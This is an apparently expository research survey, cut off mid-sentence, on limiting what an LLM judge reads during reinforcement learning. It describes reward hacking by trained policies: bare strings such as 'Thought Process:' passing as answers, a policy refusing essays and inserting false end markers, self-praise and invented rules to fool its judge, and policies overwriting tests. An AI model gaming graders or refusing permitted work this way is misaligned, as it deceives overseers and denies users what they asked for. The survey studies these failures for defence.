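# Restricting What an LLM Judge Sees When the Task Has No Separable Answer

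## What it means to restrict a judge's input, and why a separable answer makes it work

Reinforcement learning trains a model by reward, which a language model can supply. The model being trained, called the policy, receives a prompt and writes an output. A second model, the judge, reads that output and returns a score, which serves as the reward. An update rule then changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely, and the cycle repeats over thousands of prompts. Developers use a judge for work that no simple program can check, and for mathematics and science questions whose answers come in too many equivalent forms for string matching.

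The update rule responds only to the score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) uses $r^*(x,y)$ for what the developer wants from an output $y$ to a prompt $x$, and $\tilde r(x,y)$ for the reward used in training. It defines reward hacking as optimization that moves probability towards outputs with a high $\tilde r$ and a degraded $r^*$. It treats every evaluator as a lossy compression that gives many different outputs the same score, so a fabricated argument can get the same score as a valid proof.

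One defence is to restrict what the judge reads. If the judge of an arithmetic problem sees only the final answer, "42", confident prose around it cannot sway the judge. Mathematics suits this defence unusually well, and a training run that went wrong shows why most clearly.

### A training run that collapsed

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) began with a training run that failed unexpectedly. The run trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge received the question, the 7B model's response and a reference answer, and returned YES (reward 1) or NO (reward 0). During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (word fragments), and the 7B model drifted far from its starting point. Zhao and colleagues then tested the trained model on 5,000 separate questions. 94.26%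 of its responses consisted only of "Thought Process:", and another 3% only of "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

To see how common the flaw was, they assembled ten such strings, which they call master keys: a blank space, a period, a comma, a colon, and six openers, including "Solution" and its equivalents in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each one as the response to every question in five test sets, three on math and two on general reasoning. None of the strings contains an answer, so every YES is a false accept.

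| Judge | False accepts, average | False accepts, worst string and test set |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier (specialized) | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B (retrained) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The prompt for the general-purpose judges in this test already told them to compare only the final answer with the reference, and to return NO if the solution was unclear or incomplete. It told them what to disregard, but they still saw the whole response.

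A 72-billion-parameter model can accept a colon as the solution to an algebra problem. Zhao and colleagues hypothesize that large judges solve the question themselves, then compare the reference with their own solution and ignore the response. As a partial check, they removed the question from the prompt and left only the response and reference. For Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the average rate of such false acceptances fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, a harder set. On NaturalReasoning, which has open-domain questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. They recommend omitting the question for mathematics but warn that judging general reasoning often requires it. Asking the judge to reason step by step, with a majority vote over five attempts, did not reliably help, and it raised the rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K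 from 12.8% to 87.6%.

Their own remedy was to retrain the judge. They started with 160,000 graded responses, drew 20,000 of the questions, and had GPT-4o-mini write a worked solution to each. They then cut each solution down to its first sentence and labelled it NO. They fine-tuned two Qwen models on the combined 180,000 examples to produce the Master-RMs. The smaller one still graded ordinary answers well, with a chance-corrected agreement with human graders of 0.90, where 1 is perfect. The ten test strings did not appear in the added first sentences, so the resistance generalized at least that far. But the test covers only those ten fixed strings, and a policy in training tries far more.

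### When the judge already receives only an answer

Results on a fixed set of test cases can mislead. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier (a judge that compares an answer with a reference). Its precision on a fixed set of difficult cases rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. They then used it as part of the reward for training a policy. After roughly 450 iterations, the reward began to rise faster than the correctness that GPT-4o measured on the same outputs. The policy had learned to write a lone "{" or long stretches of gibberish. The verifier's prompt presented its input as an "Extracted Answer" to compare with the reference, so its input was nominally restricted.

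*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) shows how such strings reach the judge. Its judges receive the contents of the last non-empty box in the response (mathematics prompts commonly ask for the final answer inside a box command) or, if there is no box, the last 1,000 characters. "Thought process:" has no box and is far shorter than 1,000 characters, so the judge receives the whole string, even though the restriction should block such outputs.

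Their main result concerns which flaw a policy exploits first. A string earns reward only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it, so they multiply the two rates by the number of responses per training step and call the product exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot \hat p \cdot \text{FPR},$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that follow the pattern, FPR is the judge's false accept rate for it, and $N$ is 256. In one run, the judge accepted a bare claim that the answer was correct with an invocation of unnamed theorems on 90% of problems, and a boast about "advanced algorithms" on only 61%. The policy produced the boast more often, though, at 2.13% of responses against 0.59%. The exposures come to about 3.3 for the boast and 1.35 for the theorems, and the boast won. Across 36 main runs with seven judges, a policy exploited some pattern in 12, and the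 first one exploited had the highest exposure every time. It had the highest false accept rate in only six. The six judges whose ordinary accuracy they measured scored between 0.93 and 0.99 on the policy's normal answers, which would have reassured anyone who looked no further.

The original policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, produced a hacking pattern in only 19 of 174,760 responses. This was too rare for training to reinforce, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model to produce the patterns. Even then, exploitation appeared only on hard problems, where an accepted trick is often the only rewarded response among the eight attempts at a prompt and so has a larger effect on the weights. The study is good evidence about the order in which a policy finds loopholes, but weak evidence about how often it would find them without that initial fine-tuning.

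A stricter extractor would have closed this gap. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), a paper on when reasoning models settle on an answer, counts a response with no extractable answer as a non-match. *AutoVerifier* (2026) describes a rule that compares only the final answer region and abstains when the answer is missing, conflicts with another or can't be parsed. Either rule would have stopped all 14 planted strings, because none of them has a box. But a stricter extractor also rejects some correct answers. When Lyu and colleagues checked their own box-only correctness checker by hand, it was wrong on 5 of 200 responses, all of them correct but unboxed. A policy could also learn to put the "{" inside a box.

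### Three conditions

Let $J$ be the judge and $f(y)$ what it is shown of an output $y$. The reward for a prompt $x$ is $J(x, f(y))$, with a reference answer as another input if one exists. Input restriction means choosing an $f$ that returns only part of the output, or a processed version of it. In answer extraction, $f$ returns a short span, such as the contents of the last box. In content filtering, $f$ deletes some passages and keeps the rest. The judge treats outputs with the same $f(y)$ the same way, so neither persuasive text nor good work that $f$ leaves out can earn reward.

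*VerifyBench* (Li, Li et al., 2025) formalizes the same choice with a function that gives the verifier either an extracted answer or the complete response. On about 4,000 science and mathematics questions, the best specialized verifier, limited to a short verdict, reached 90.96% accuracy with complete responses and 89.07% with extracted answers. The paper argues that future verifiers should avoid extraction as far as possible, because extraction errors carry over into the verdict. That drawback is real, but the responses came from a model that had not been trained against these verifiers, so the benchmark cannot measure how well extraction protects against a policy that learns to exploit them. Losing two points of accuracy may be acceptable if it prevents a policy from learning to answer "Thought process:".

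For the trade to pay off, three things have to be true:

- The view settles the question that the reward is supposed to answer.
- The view leaves little room for persuasion, meaning that few of its possible values could move the judge for reasons other than quality.
- The extractor is itself hard to mislead, because the policy's training pressure falls on $f$ as well as on $J$.

### One letter and three hundred words

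Take a multiple-choice question with options A to D, and let $f$ reduce the response to one letter or to "no answer".

The letter is enough if the developer only wants to know whether the policy chose the keyed option. It does not show whether the reasoning was sound, and a blind guess is right one time in four. Wang and colleagues consider this a real gap, because rewarding only the checkable result encourages guesses and invented reasoning.

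The judge's view has only five possible values, which leaves almost no room for persuasion. A string comparison can even replace the language model, removing the risk that it will be persuaded. This advantage fades quickly as answers grow. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers for mathematics were right more than 99% of the time when they accepted an answer, but rejected on average 14% of the correct ones, typically because the form differed from the reference. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a strong model-based verifier matters most for training on answers that are hard to verify. Using a language model as the judge again means that it sees an answer field that can hold text that could sway it, such as "{".

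Extracting even a single letter requires careful rules. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) specifies that the letter may stand alone in a box or on a line, that it must be one of the item's own options, and that it does not count if another letter directly follows it, so "the answer is Because" yields nothing instead of B. One extractor in that study still returned answers for responses that stated none, in 10.0% of a base model's outputs and 4.2% of those from its counterpart after reinforcement learning. A variant that read only the last box often missed answers. In every comparison between two models, it either extracted answers from fewer than half of one model's outputs or had extraction rates for the two models that were more than 20 percentage points apart. A developer can find these ordinary engineering faults by checking a sample by hand, because anyone can see which letter a response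 gives.

Now suppose the prompt asks for a 300-word story about a lighthouse keeper who receives a letter, and the reward is meant to reflect how good the story is. A judge that sees the whole story has everything it needs to assess it, but the policy can use any part of the story to try to manipulate the judge. One policy trained to write stories did learn to address its judge. Showing the judge only the final sentence removes most of that opportunity, but it also hides the pacing, the voice and whatever made the ending matter. A 40-word plot summary also restricts what the judge sees, but a well-written story and a clumsy one can have the same plot. The model that writes the summary also has to read the whole story, so the policy can try to manipulate that model instead.

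Suppose $f$ deletes only the sentences that address the judge. "Reader, you will not forget what she did next" may be a plea for a high score or an old device of fiction. A filter strict enough to catch the plea will also damage stories that use the device legitimately, and a lenient filter lets the policy rephrase its pleas until one passes. Nobody can check the filter by hand as they can check the letter, because they would have to judge the story first to know whether the filter removed anything of value.

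A single choice of $f$ meets all three conditions for the letter, but for the story, each change that brings $f$ closer to meeting one condition moves it further from meeting another. Whether any view could avoid this tradeoff depends on how much information about quality a view can carry.

Researchers have proposed substitutes for tasks that have no answer letter to extract. The mildest is filtered text, from which a program or model removes passages that address the judge or praise the output. Neutralized text is rewritten in a plain, uniform style so that tone, length and formatting influence the judge less. For research reports, an extractor can list the factual claims and give the judge that list instead of the prose. For agents, which are models that act over many steps, a system can select the one type of evidence relevant to each requirement. A judge of a customer-support agent can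 read only the final reply, without the steps that led to it. A program can also compare the final state of the files or the database with the required state, without reading the agent's own account.

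## Stories, essays and chat replies that contain text addressed to the judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a broad mix of requests without answer keys, using rewards from a judge that read each output in full. The model learned to address the judge. After about 1,100 steps, it answered an ordinary essay request with a refusal, followed by an argument that the refusal was right. The judge gave such outputs close to the highest possible score, and so did a much larger judge whose scores were not used as rewards.

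### Two kinds of judge, two opposite curves

Liu and colleagues treated the scores of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the standard. It scored outputs from other models on a scale from 0 to 9, producing about 164,000 examples, which they used to fine-tune Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as training judges. These judges supplied the reward for training three small policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200 steps on about 117,000 new requests. During this training, gpt-oss-120b also scored the policies on 1,000 held-out requests as a check on the training judges.

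The non-reasoning judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, output a score directly. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, write out their thinking first. They learned this in two stages. In the first, called distillation, they imitated the reasoning that gpt-oss-120b had written as well as its scores. The second was reinforcement learning, with a reward that shrinks as the predicted score $\hat s$ moves away from the reference score $s$:

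$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat s - s)^2}{81}$$

An invalid score earned −1. This second stage mainly fixed formatting errors such as endless repetition, which fell from 5–10% of judgments to under 1%.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up severely reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. A larger training judge delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall. Penalizing the Llama policy for drifting from its starting point didn't help at any of the four strengths tried.

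With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, scores from gpt-oss-120b also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 of the Llama policy's outputs and found the same strategy throughout, which the score curves alone would not have revealed. The policy refuses a harmless request, adds a false marker to suggest that its output has ended, praises the refusal, and invents a rule that forbids what the user asked for. The text after the marker can then pass for part of the judge's instructions. In one judgment that they reproduce in full, gpt-oss-120b treated the invented rule as real, reported no adversarial content, and gave a 9 to a response that did not contain the essay the user had asked for.

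The judges' accuracy on fixed examples did not predict this split. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.82 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.94. Liu and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge without distillation. It scored 85.10, less than a point lower, but gpt-oss-120b's scores for the policies trained with it still fell, as they had for policies trained with the non-reasoning judges.

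Distillation therefore matters a great deal, and the most likely reason is that it passes on the reference judge's weaknesses along with its strengths. A distilled judge imitates how gpt-oss-120b arrives at a score, so a trick that works on the distilled judge has a good chance of working on gpt-oss-120b too. A non-reasoning judge learns the scores but reaches them in its own way, so text that fools it often doesn't work on gpt-oss-120b. This explanation is an inference, since the experiment shows only that distillation is necessary for the effect. It is also incomplete, because the trick worked on GPT-4.1, which played no part in the distillation.

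Longer reasoning by the judge had a similar effect. Liu and colleagues distilled 8-billion-parameter judges that wrote on average 43, 200 or 982 tokens before scoring. Policies trained with the shortest-reasoning judge had the worst losses under gpt-oss-120b, and those trained with the longest-reasoning judge had the highest scores. In this experiment, training with a better judge produced a policy that could fool better judges.

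### A benchmark score close to o3's

Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark in which a judge, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's response with a baseline model's. Its creative-writing part has 250 requests and uses Gemini 2.0 Flash as the baseline. The scores below are percentages and include the benchmark's adjustment for style.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
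| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |

The Llama policy's training didn't use this benchmark, its judge or its pairwise format. The policy's success there means that a capable judge can give a high creative-writing score to a policy that doesn't write what the user asked for. However, the Qwen policies didn't do as well on the benchmark, and GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so the result might not hold for a newer judge.

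The pairwise policy in the table was trained with a judge that picks the better of two outputs. Each output's reward is the share of other outputs to the same request that it beats. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of outputs, and training took about six times as long. The policy again produced false endings and self-praise, and it also restated the user's request with extra requirements that its own response met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's requirements, which made the competing response look incomplete.

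Early trials had produced this kind of manipulation, so Liu and colleagues had tried to prevent it from the start. In the judge prompt, they put the output between fixed markers and instructed the judge to treat everything between them as the output and to give very poor marks to anything written to win a high score. After seeing the learned pattern, they changed the prompt's format, content and structure, described the pattern explicitly, and added rules to the system message, which a model is supposed to prioritize over other text. gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect the pattern.

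Rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular request, did no better. Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b write them and gave them to the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge. Agreement rose from 41.73 to 60.90 before the judge was fine-tuned and from 87.82 to 89.72 afterward, but policies trained with the fine-tuned judge with rubrics still hacked the reward. Giving the judge criteria doesn't stop a policy from claiming to have met them.

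### Markers and cuts

All of these attempts advised the judge about text it could still read. A restricted view would change the text itself. Fixed delimiters are the simplest candidate, but on their own they restrict nothing, because the judge still reads everything between them. The Llama policy did not need to copy the real delimiter, since its false marker used different words. A program looking for the exact string would have ignored that marker, but a language model can mistake an approximate marker for a real one. A new random delimiter for every judgment would therefore stop only a policy that had learned to copy the fixed one.

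Delimiters are more effective when a program uses them to extract text. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), the policy writes its final answer between two tags, and the reward depends on how well the text between them meets a rubric. The tags work like a boxed answer in mathematics, but they can hold a whole essay, so the policy has as much room as before to plead with the judge.

A program could also delete everything after the first end marker. For the pattern that Liu and colleagues describe, this would leave a short refusal and remove the self-praise and most of the invented rule, so writing past the marker would not raise the score. But the developer has to specify which phrases count as markers, and many of them also appear in honest writing. A play may have "The End" before its epilogue, and a novel in letters has a sign-off every few pages. The developer also has to make the same cut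 in what users see, or they will still receive whatever follows the marker.

### How well detectors find such text

A detector could instead look for grader-directed text anywhere in the output. The nearest measurement from a training run comes from Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026). In *OPD Before RL*, they trained small models on science questions with a judge that checks a rubric, and compared two policies. The first began by imitating complete answers from a larger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximize its score. The second began by matching the larger model's word probabilities on the policy's own drafts.

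A list of keywords and phrases flagged 75.2% of the first policy's responses after 600 steps of reinforcement learning, typically for claiming to be correct, complete or in line with the rubric. It flagged 1.7% of the second policy's responses at the same point. The same judge then regraded the flagged responses, with instructions to quote supporting text and give no credit for bare claims. The first policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the second's from 0.894 to 0.889. The first policy's drop suggests most of its flags were justified. The study does not report how many such responses the list missed.

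In another run, the first policy learned to write outlines of what an answer should discuss instead of answering. A simple rule flags any response with at least five bullet points that open with an instruction such as "Discuss". It flagged 42.6% of the policy's outputs, but Wang, Shi and colleagues note that it also flags valid procedural advice.

Prompt injection means planting text in a prompt, an email or a web page to redirect the model that reads it. Studies of it report both detection and false-alarm rates. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested detectors on kinds of data they were not trained on, and *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) compared general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, with purpose-built classifiers. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) reports how many attacks several methods catch at a 1% false-alarm rate.

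| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI Guard v2 | 8% (indirect injections) | 4.2% | *When Benchmarks Lie* |
| Deepset v2 | 99.8% | 82.4% | *When Benchmarks Lie* |
| Prompted Llama model, most lenient wording | 11% (indirect injections) | 1.4% | *When Benchmarks Lie* |
| Same model, strictest wording | 93% (indirect injections) | 18.9% | *When Benchmarks Lie* |
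| Six general-purpose and specialized judges | 95–98% | 0% | *Same Attack, Different Judge* |
| Several methods at a fixed false-alarm rate | 0.9–12.5% | 1% | *From Detection to Decision* |

The rates vary too much for any of them to serve as an estimate for stories. The best row comes from one test with fixed attacks, but a policy in training adapts to the detector. Thresholds also transfer badly. In the same test, Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta, gave injected texts a median score of 0.002, and the usual threshold of 0.5 would have flagged none of them.

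Harmless instructions are a particular problem for detectors. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) evaluated fifteen detectors and left out two others because they flagged every excerpt from ordinary README files, which explain how to install and use software. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) concluded that a low false-alarm rate requires fine-tuning a classifier on the narrow task of detecting injections.

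Using a language model as the detector usually improves accuracy. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) found that general-purpose models beat smaller specialized classifiers. But a language-model detector reads the same text as the judge and can be misled by the same kind of appeal. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) appended a short instruction to each attack, telling the detector that the content was safe. The miss rate of a 7-billion-parameter language model rose, while that of two conventional classifiers fell.

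### Orders, letters and invented rules in fiction

A detector of grader-directed text looks for instructions to the reader and for self-endorsement, but honest writing contains plenty of both. In a novel, a sergeant gives orders, or a character writes a letter telling the recipient to burn it. Much of a screenplay is directions to the actors and crew. In a role-playing game, the narrator quotes newly invented rules, and a character may refuse a request because of them. A user who requests a cover letter is asking for self-praise.

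A passage's wording alone often doesn't show whom it addresses, as with the lighthouse story's appeal to its reader. A detector therefore needs to see the user's request and sometimes the whole story, which gives the policy more text it can use to influence the detector.

Every part of the Llama policy's trick can also appear in an honest response, including the refusal, since some requests should be refused. The invented rule is the easiest part to check. The developer can give the judge a list of the real usage rules, so that a refusal citing any other rule earns no credit. Rules inside a fictional world need an exemption, and the judge has to recognize where the fiction begins.

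The stricter grading prompt in *OPD Before RL* takes a similar approach. It names several kinds of grader-directed text and lists what the grader must not penalize, including headings, summaries, and advice or discussion of evaluation that the user asked for. These exemptions make sense for science and health questions. Fiction would need a much longer list, and a policy can learn to write grader-directed text that fits any exemption on it.

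### Whose turns the judge should see in a conversation

In a conversation with several turns, the judge needs to see every user message. The user may have set up a game in the first message, banned a topic in the third and asked for a frank self-assessment in the fifth. Without those messages, the judge would mistake a proper reply for text addressed to the judge.

These messages must come from the stored record of the conversation, which must keep each turn's speaker separate from its text. Otherwise the policy can write text that looks like a user's message inside its own reply. The pairwise Llama policy did something similar when it restated the request with extra requirements.

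The policy's earlier turns are harder to handle. A judge that never sees them cannot notice when a reply contradicts an earlier one, forgets a name or repeats a joke. But if the judge does see them, a passage planted in the second turn can raise the score of the sixth. The training judge in *OPD Before RL* scores only the last reply but receives the whole conversation, so earlier turns can still influence the score. A reasonable compromise is to show the earlier replies as context and run them through the same filter as the last one. Developers would have to accept that the filter will damage some of them, and that a later reply can then seem to respond to text that was never there.

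### Remove the passage, withhold credit or give zero

Once a detector flags a passage, the developer has to decide what happens to the reward. Deleting the passage seems fair, because the rest of the output keeps its score, but it leaves the policy with a reason to keep trying. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an honest output earns $s$ on the scale from 0 to 9, that a plea which gets through earns 9, and that the detector catches a share $d$ of pleas. With deletion, an output with a plea earns on average

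$$d\,s + (1-d)\cdot 9,$$

which is more than $s$ whenever $s$ is below 9. At $s=5$ and $d=0.95$ the advantage is only 0.2 points, but the few pleas that get through stand out among the outputs to the same request, and training reinforces exactly those.

Giving zero to the whole output changes the incentive. The expected reward is now $9(1-d)$ for a plea and $s(1-a)$ for an honest output, where $a$ is the false-alarm rate. With $d=0.95$ and $a=0.05$, the honest output has the higher expected reward when $s$ is above about 0.47. If detection drops to 50%, the threshold rises to about 4.7. Zero reward therefore deters pleas least on requests that the policy handles badly. In mathematics, too, Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems.

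Detection would probably drop. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on coding problems that it could cheat on by overwriting the tests. They penalized outputs that a detector flagged, with the threshold set to give 5% false alarms on validation data. The detector was either a language model or a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. Most runs still learned to cheat. When the detector was a language model, the share of cheating outputs with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%. On three of the runs, accuracy dropped by 43% for the detector and by 30% to 34% for three other judges that the policy had not been trained against. As with the Llama policy, learning to fool one judge also helped the policy fool others.

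Wong and colleagues also tried dropping flagged outputs from the training update, so that they counted neither for nor against the policy. With probes, this stopped the policy from learning to shift its activations away from what the probe detects, although the policy still found forms of cheating that the probe had missed from the start. With language-model detectors, dropping flagged outputs did not help. Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating, but at the harshest setting 40% of runs ended up giving only wrong answers.

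*OPD Before RL* uses a milder option in its stricter grader. The grader gives no credit for a claim of quality but still credits what the response actually provides, and its prompt forbids giving zero to a response that mixes the two. For a criterion about content, the grader must quote a supporting line, and a script checks that the line appears in the response. This works for a derivation. But the prompt lets the grader leave the evidence blank for qualities of the whole response, which include most of what makes a story good, such as its pacing.

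Some developers ban the behaviour in the judging criteria. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) describes how Moonshot AI had its Kimi K2 model compare pairs of its own responses. According to DigitalOcean, the rules for these comparisons ruled out opening praise and justification. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that He and colleagues added similar criteria after their policies learned to write long self-evaluations. Such a ban does little harm to a chat assistant's replies, but it could defeat the purpose of a story with a boastful narrator. The judge that enforces the ban also reads the text, and Liu and colleagues' judge also had a rule against adversarial text.

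Another possibility is to improve the judge instead of filtering its input. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) used adversarial training to refine a judge and reported better writing from a 7-billion-parameter model. The task was to write Chinese greetings, which are short and conventional, so the result is weak evidence about longer fiction.

### One affected output in a hundred

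Text addressed to the judge is rare early in training, so even an accurate detector's flags are mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 outputs, 1% of which contain such text, a detector that catches 95% of those cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would produce 95 correct flags and 495 false alarms.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader-directed text | 95 | 5 | 100 |
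| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged outputs, or about 16%, are real cases, so a person checking them by hand would read about six to find one. If 75% of outputs were affected, roughly the share that the phrase list flagged in the first science policy, about 98% of the outputs flagged by the same detector would be real cases. A benchmark can mislead in the same way. Attacks make up 88.2% of the test set in *From Detection to Decision*, and the paper partly attributes some of its high scores to this.

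The effect of the 495 false alarms on the policy depends on which responses are wrongly flagged. Wong and colleagues simulated detectors with random errors by flipping some of the true labels. Even at 70% accuracy, these detectors suppressed cheating and improved performance at least as well as the real ones. Random errors add noise without giving the policy a pattern to learn.

A detector's false alarms on fiction would cluster on stories that contain a letter, an order or a quoted rule. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,900 harmless outputs contain one of these devices, and 450 of the 495 false alarms fall on them. If flagged outputs get zero reward, a story with such a device loses its whole reward 45% of the time, against 0.5% for the others. To get the same average reward, it has to score about 1.8 times as high as a story without one. The policy would learn to leave these devices out, and someone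 who saw only the overall false-alarm rate of 5% would not notice the problem.

Policies do learn habits like this. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a lie detector supplied part of the training signal, and the smallest Qwen model learned to open nearly all its responses with "Unfortunately". Many of those responses were truthful, but the opening seems to have earned reward regardless of what followed.

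Wong and colleagues recommend a low threshold for their own tasks, which catches more cheating but also raises more false alarms. That advice suits code, where a policy can usually rewrite a wrongly flagged program without any loss to the user. But if a novel told in letters is flagged, the policy can't remove the letters without losing the novel's form.

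## Removing style, length and formatting before text is scored

A detector has to decide which passages of an output are suspect, and it will often be wrong on fiction. Neutralizing style avoids that decision by treating every output alike. A developer can try to do this in four ways: tell the judge to ignore style, correct the scores afterwards by regression, strip the markup with a fixed program, or have a model rewrite every output in one standard style. Only the last two restrict what the judge sees, because the first two leave it reading the original text.

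### How far verdicts move when the content stays the same

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown (plain-text codes for headings, bold type and lists) and one in plain prose. An unbiased judge would call every pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers markdown minus the share in which it prefers prose. Another 50 pairs each contained an answer and a padded version about 2.8 times as long. Researchers usually have a model write such padding. For example, the prompt in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) asks for relevant but redundant sentences that add no new information and don't change the style.

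| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for padding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Some preference for markdown might be fair because it can make an answer easier to read, but four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two people who judged 30 of the pairs. Two people is a very small sample, though the gap is wide. The judges that preferred padding could still recognize a complete answer. When Soumik cut answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges preferred the full version in at least 88% of cases.

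*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports a much more reassuring result. Across 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict stayed below 0.011 on MT-Bench, a set of chat comparisons. The judges include Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, which have the two strongest preferences for padding in the table above. Both results can be right, because length varies along with the answers' other differences in ordinary pairs. A correlation near zero therefore doesn't rule out a length preference that appears when the content is equal.

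Padding can lower a score when the judge grades one answer at a time. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* that padding reduced GPT-4o's average score from 9.12 to 8.78 out of 10. However, they kept only padded answers that the same judge had already scored at 9 or more, which limits how far the average could fall.

Padding that hides a mistake is the worst case for training. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built pairs of answers in which one has a planted error. They made a polished version of each pair and a version in which the wrong answer is about twice as long. They counted a judge as robust on a pair only if it picked the right answer in both the plain and the altered version. On 245 hard pairs, Llama 3.3 70B was robust 73.9% of the time with polishing but only 32.2% with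 padding. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 84.7% in both cases. Each of these pairs had misled at least one judge, so the rates would be higher on ordinary pairs.

Style probably matters most when two outputs are otherwise close. This is common in reinforcement learning, where the reward often depends on comparing several attempts by the same policy at the same prompt.

### Telling the judge to ignore style

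A warning in the judge's prompt takes almost no effort to add. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested one in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, using arithmetic questions where length or elaborate formatting favours the wrong answer, with 500 questions for each bias. They also tried a second pass, in which the judge reviews its first verdict for bias and decides again. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

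| Judge | Length: standard prompt | Length: warning | Length: second pass | Formatting: standard prompt | Formatting: warning | Formatting: second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0 | 95.2 | 98.6 | 97.6 | 96.8 | 98.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.0 | 94.4 | 95.8 | 95.2 | 94.6 | 97.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 76.4 | 75.4 | 91.6 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 95.6 |

The warning slightly lowered accuracy in five of the six comparisons. It worked much better against fabricated citations, raising Gemma's accuracy from 51.0% to 74.8% and Claude's from 78.8% to 90.6%. A judge warned about citations can disregard them, but length and layout affect the whole text, which may be why a general warning has so little effect. The second pass helped in all six comparisons but required more computation for every output. Yin and colleagues tested only factual questions and note that the results might not carry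 over to creative writing or open-ended dialogue.

Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict also helps somewhat. In Soumik's test, this reduced the preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding a scoring rubric and judging each pair in both orders raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, but its preference for markdown rose slightly, to 0.73. Better agreement with people therefore doesn't show that a judge has stopped rewarding style.

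### Correcting the scores by regression

Regression was the main remedy in 2024, and some benchmarks still use it. AlpacaEval has a GPT-4 Turbo judge compare a model's responses to 805 requests with those of a fixed baseline model, and reports the percentage that the model wins. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that length easily distorts this percentage. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary responses when asked to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

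Their correction fits a formula to the judge's recorded verdicts. In slightly simplified notation, the probability that the model wins on request $x$ is

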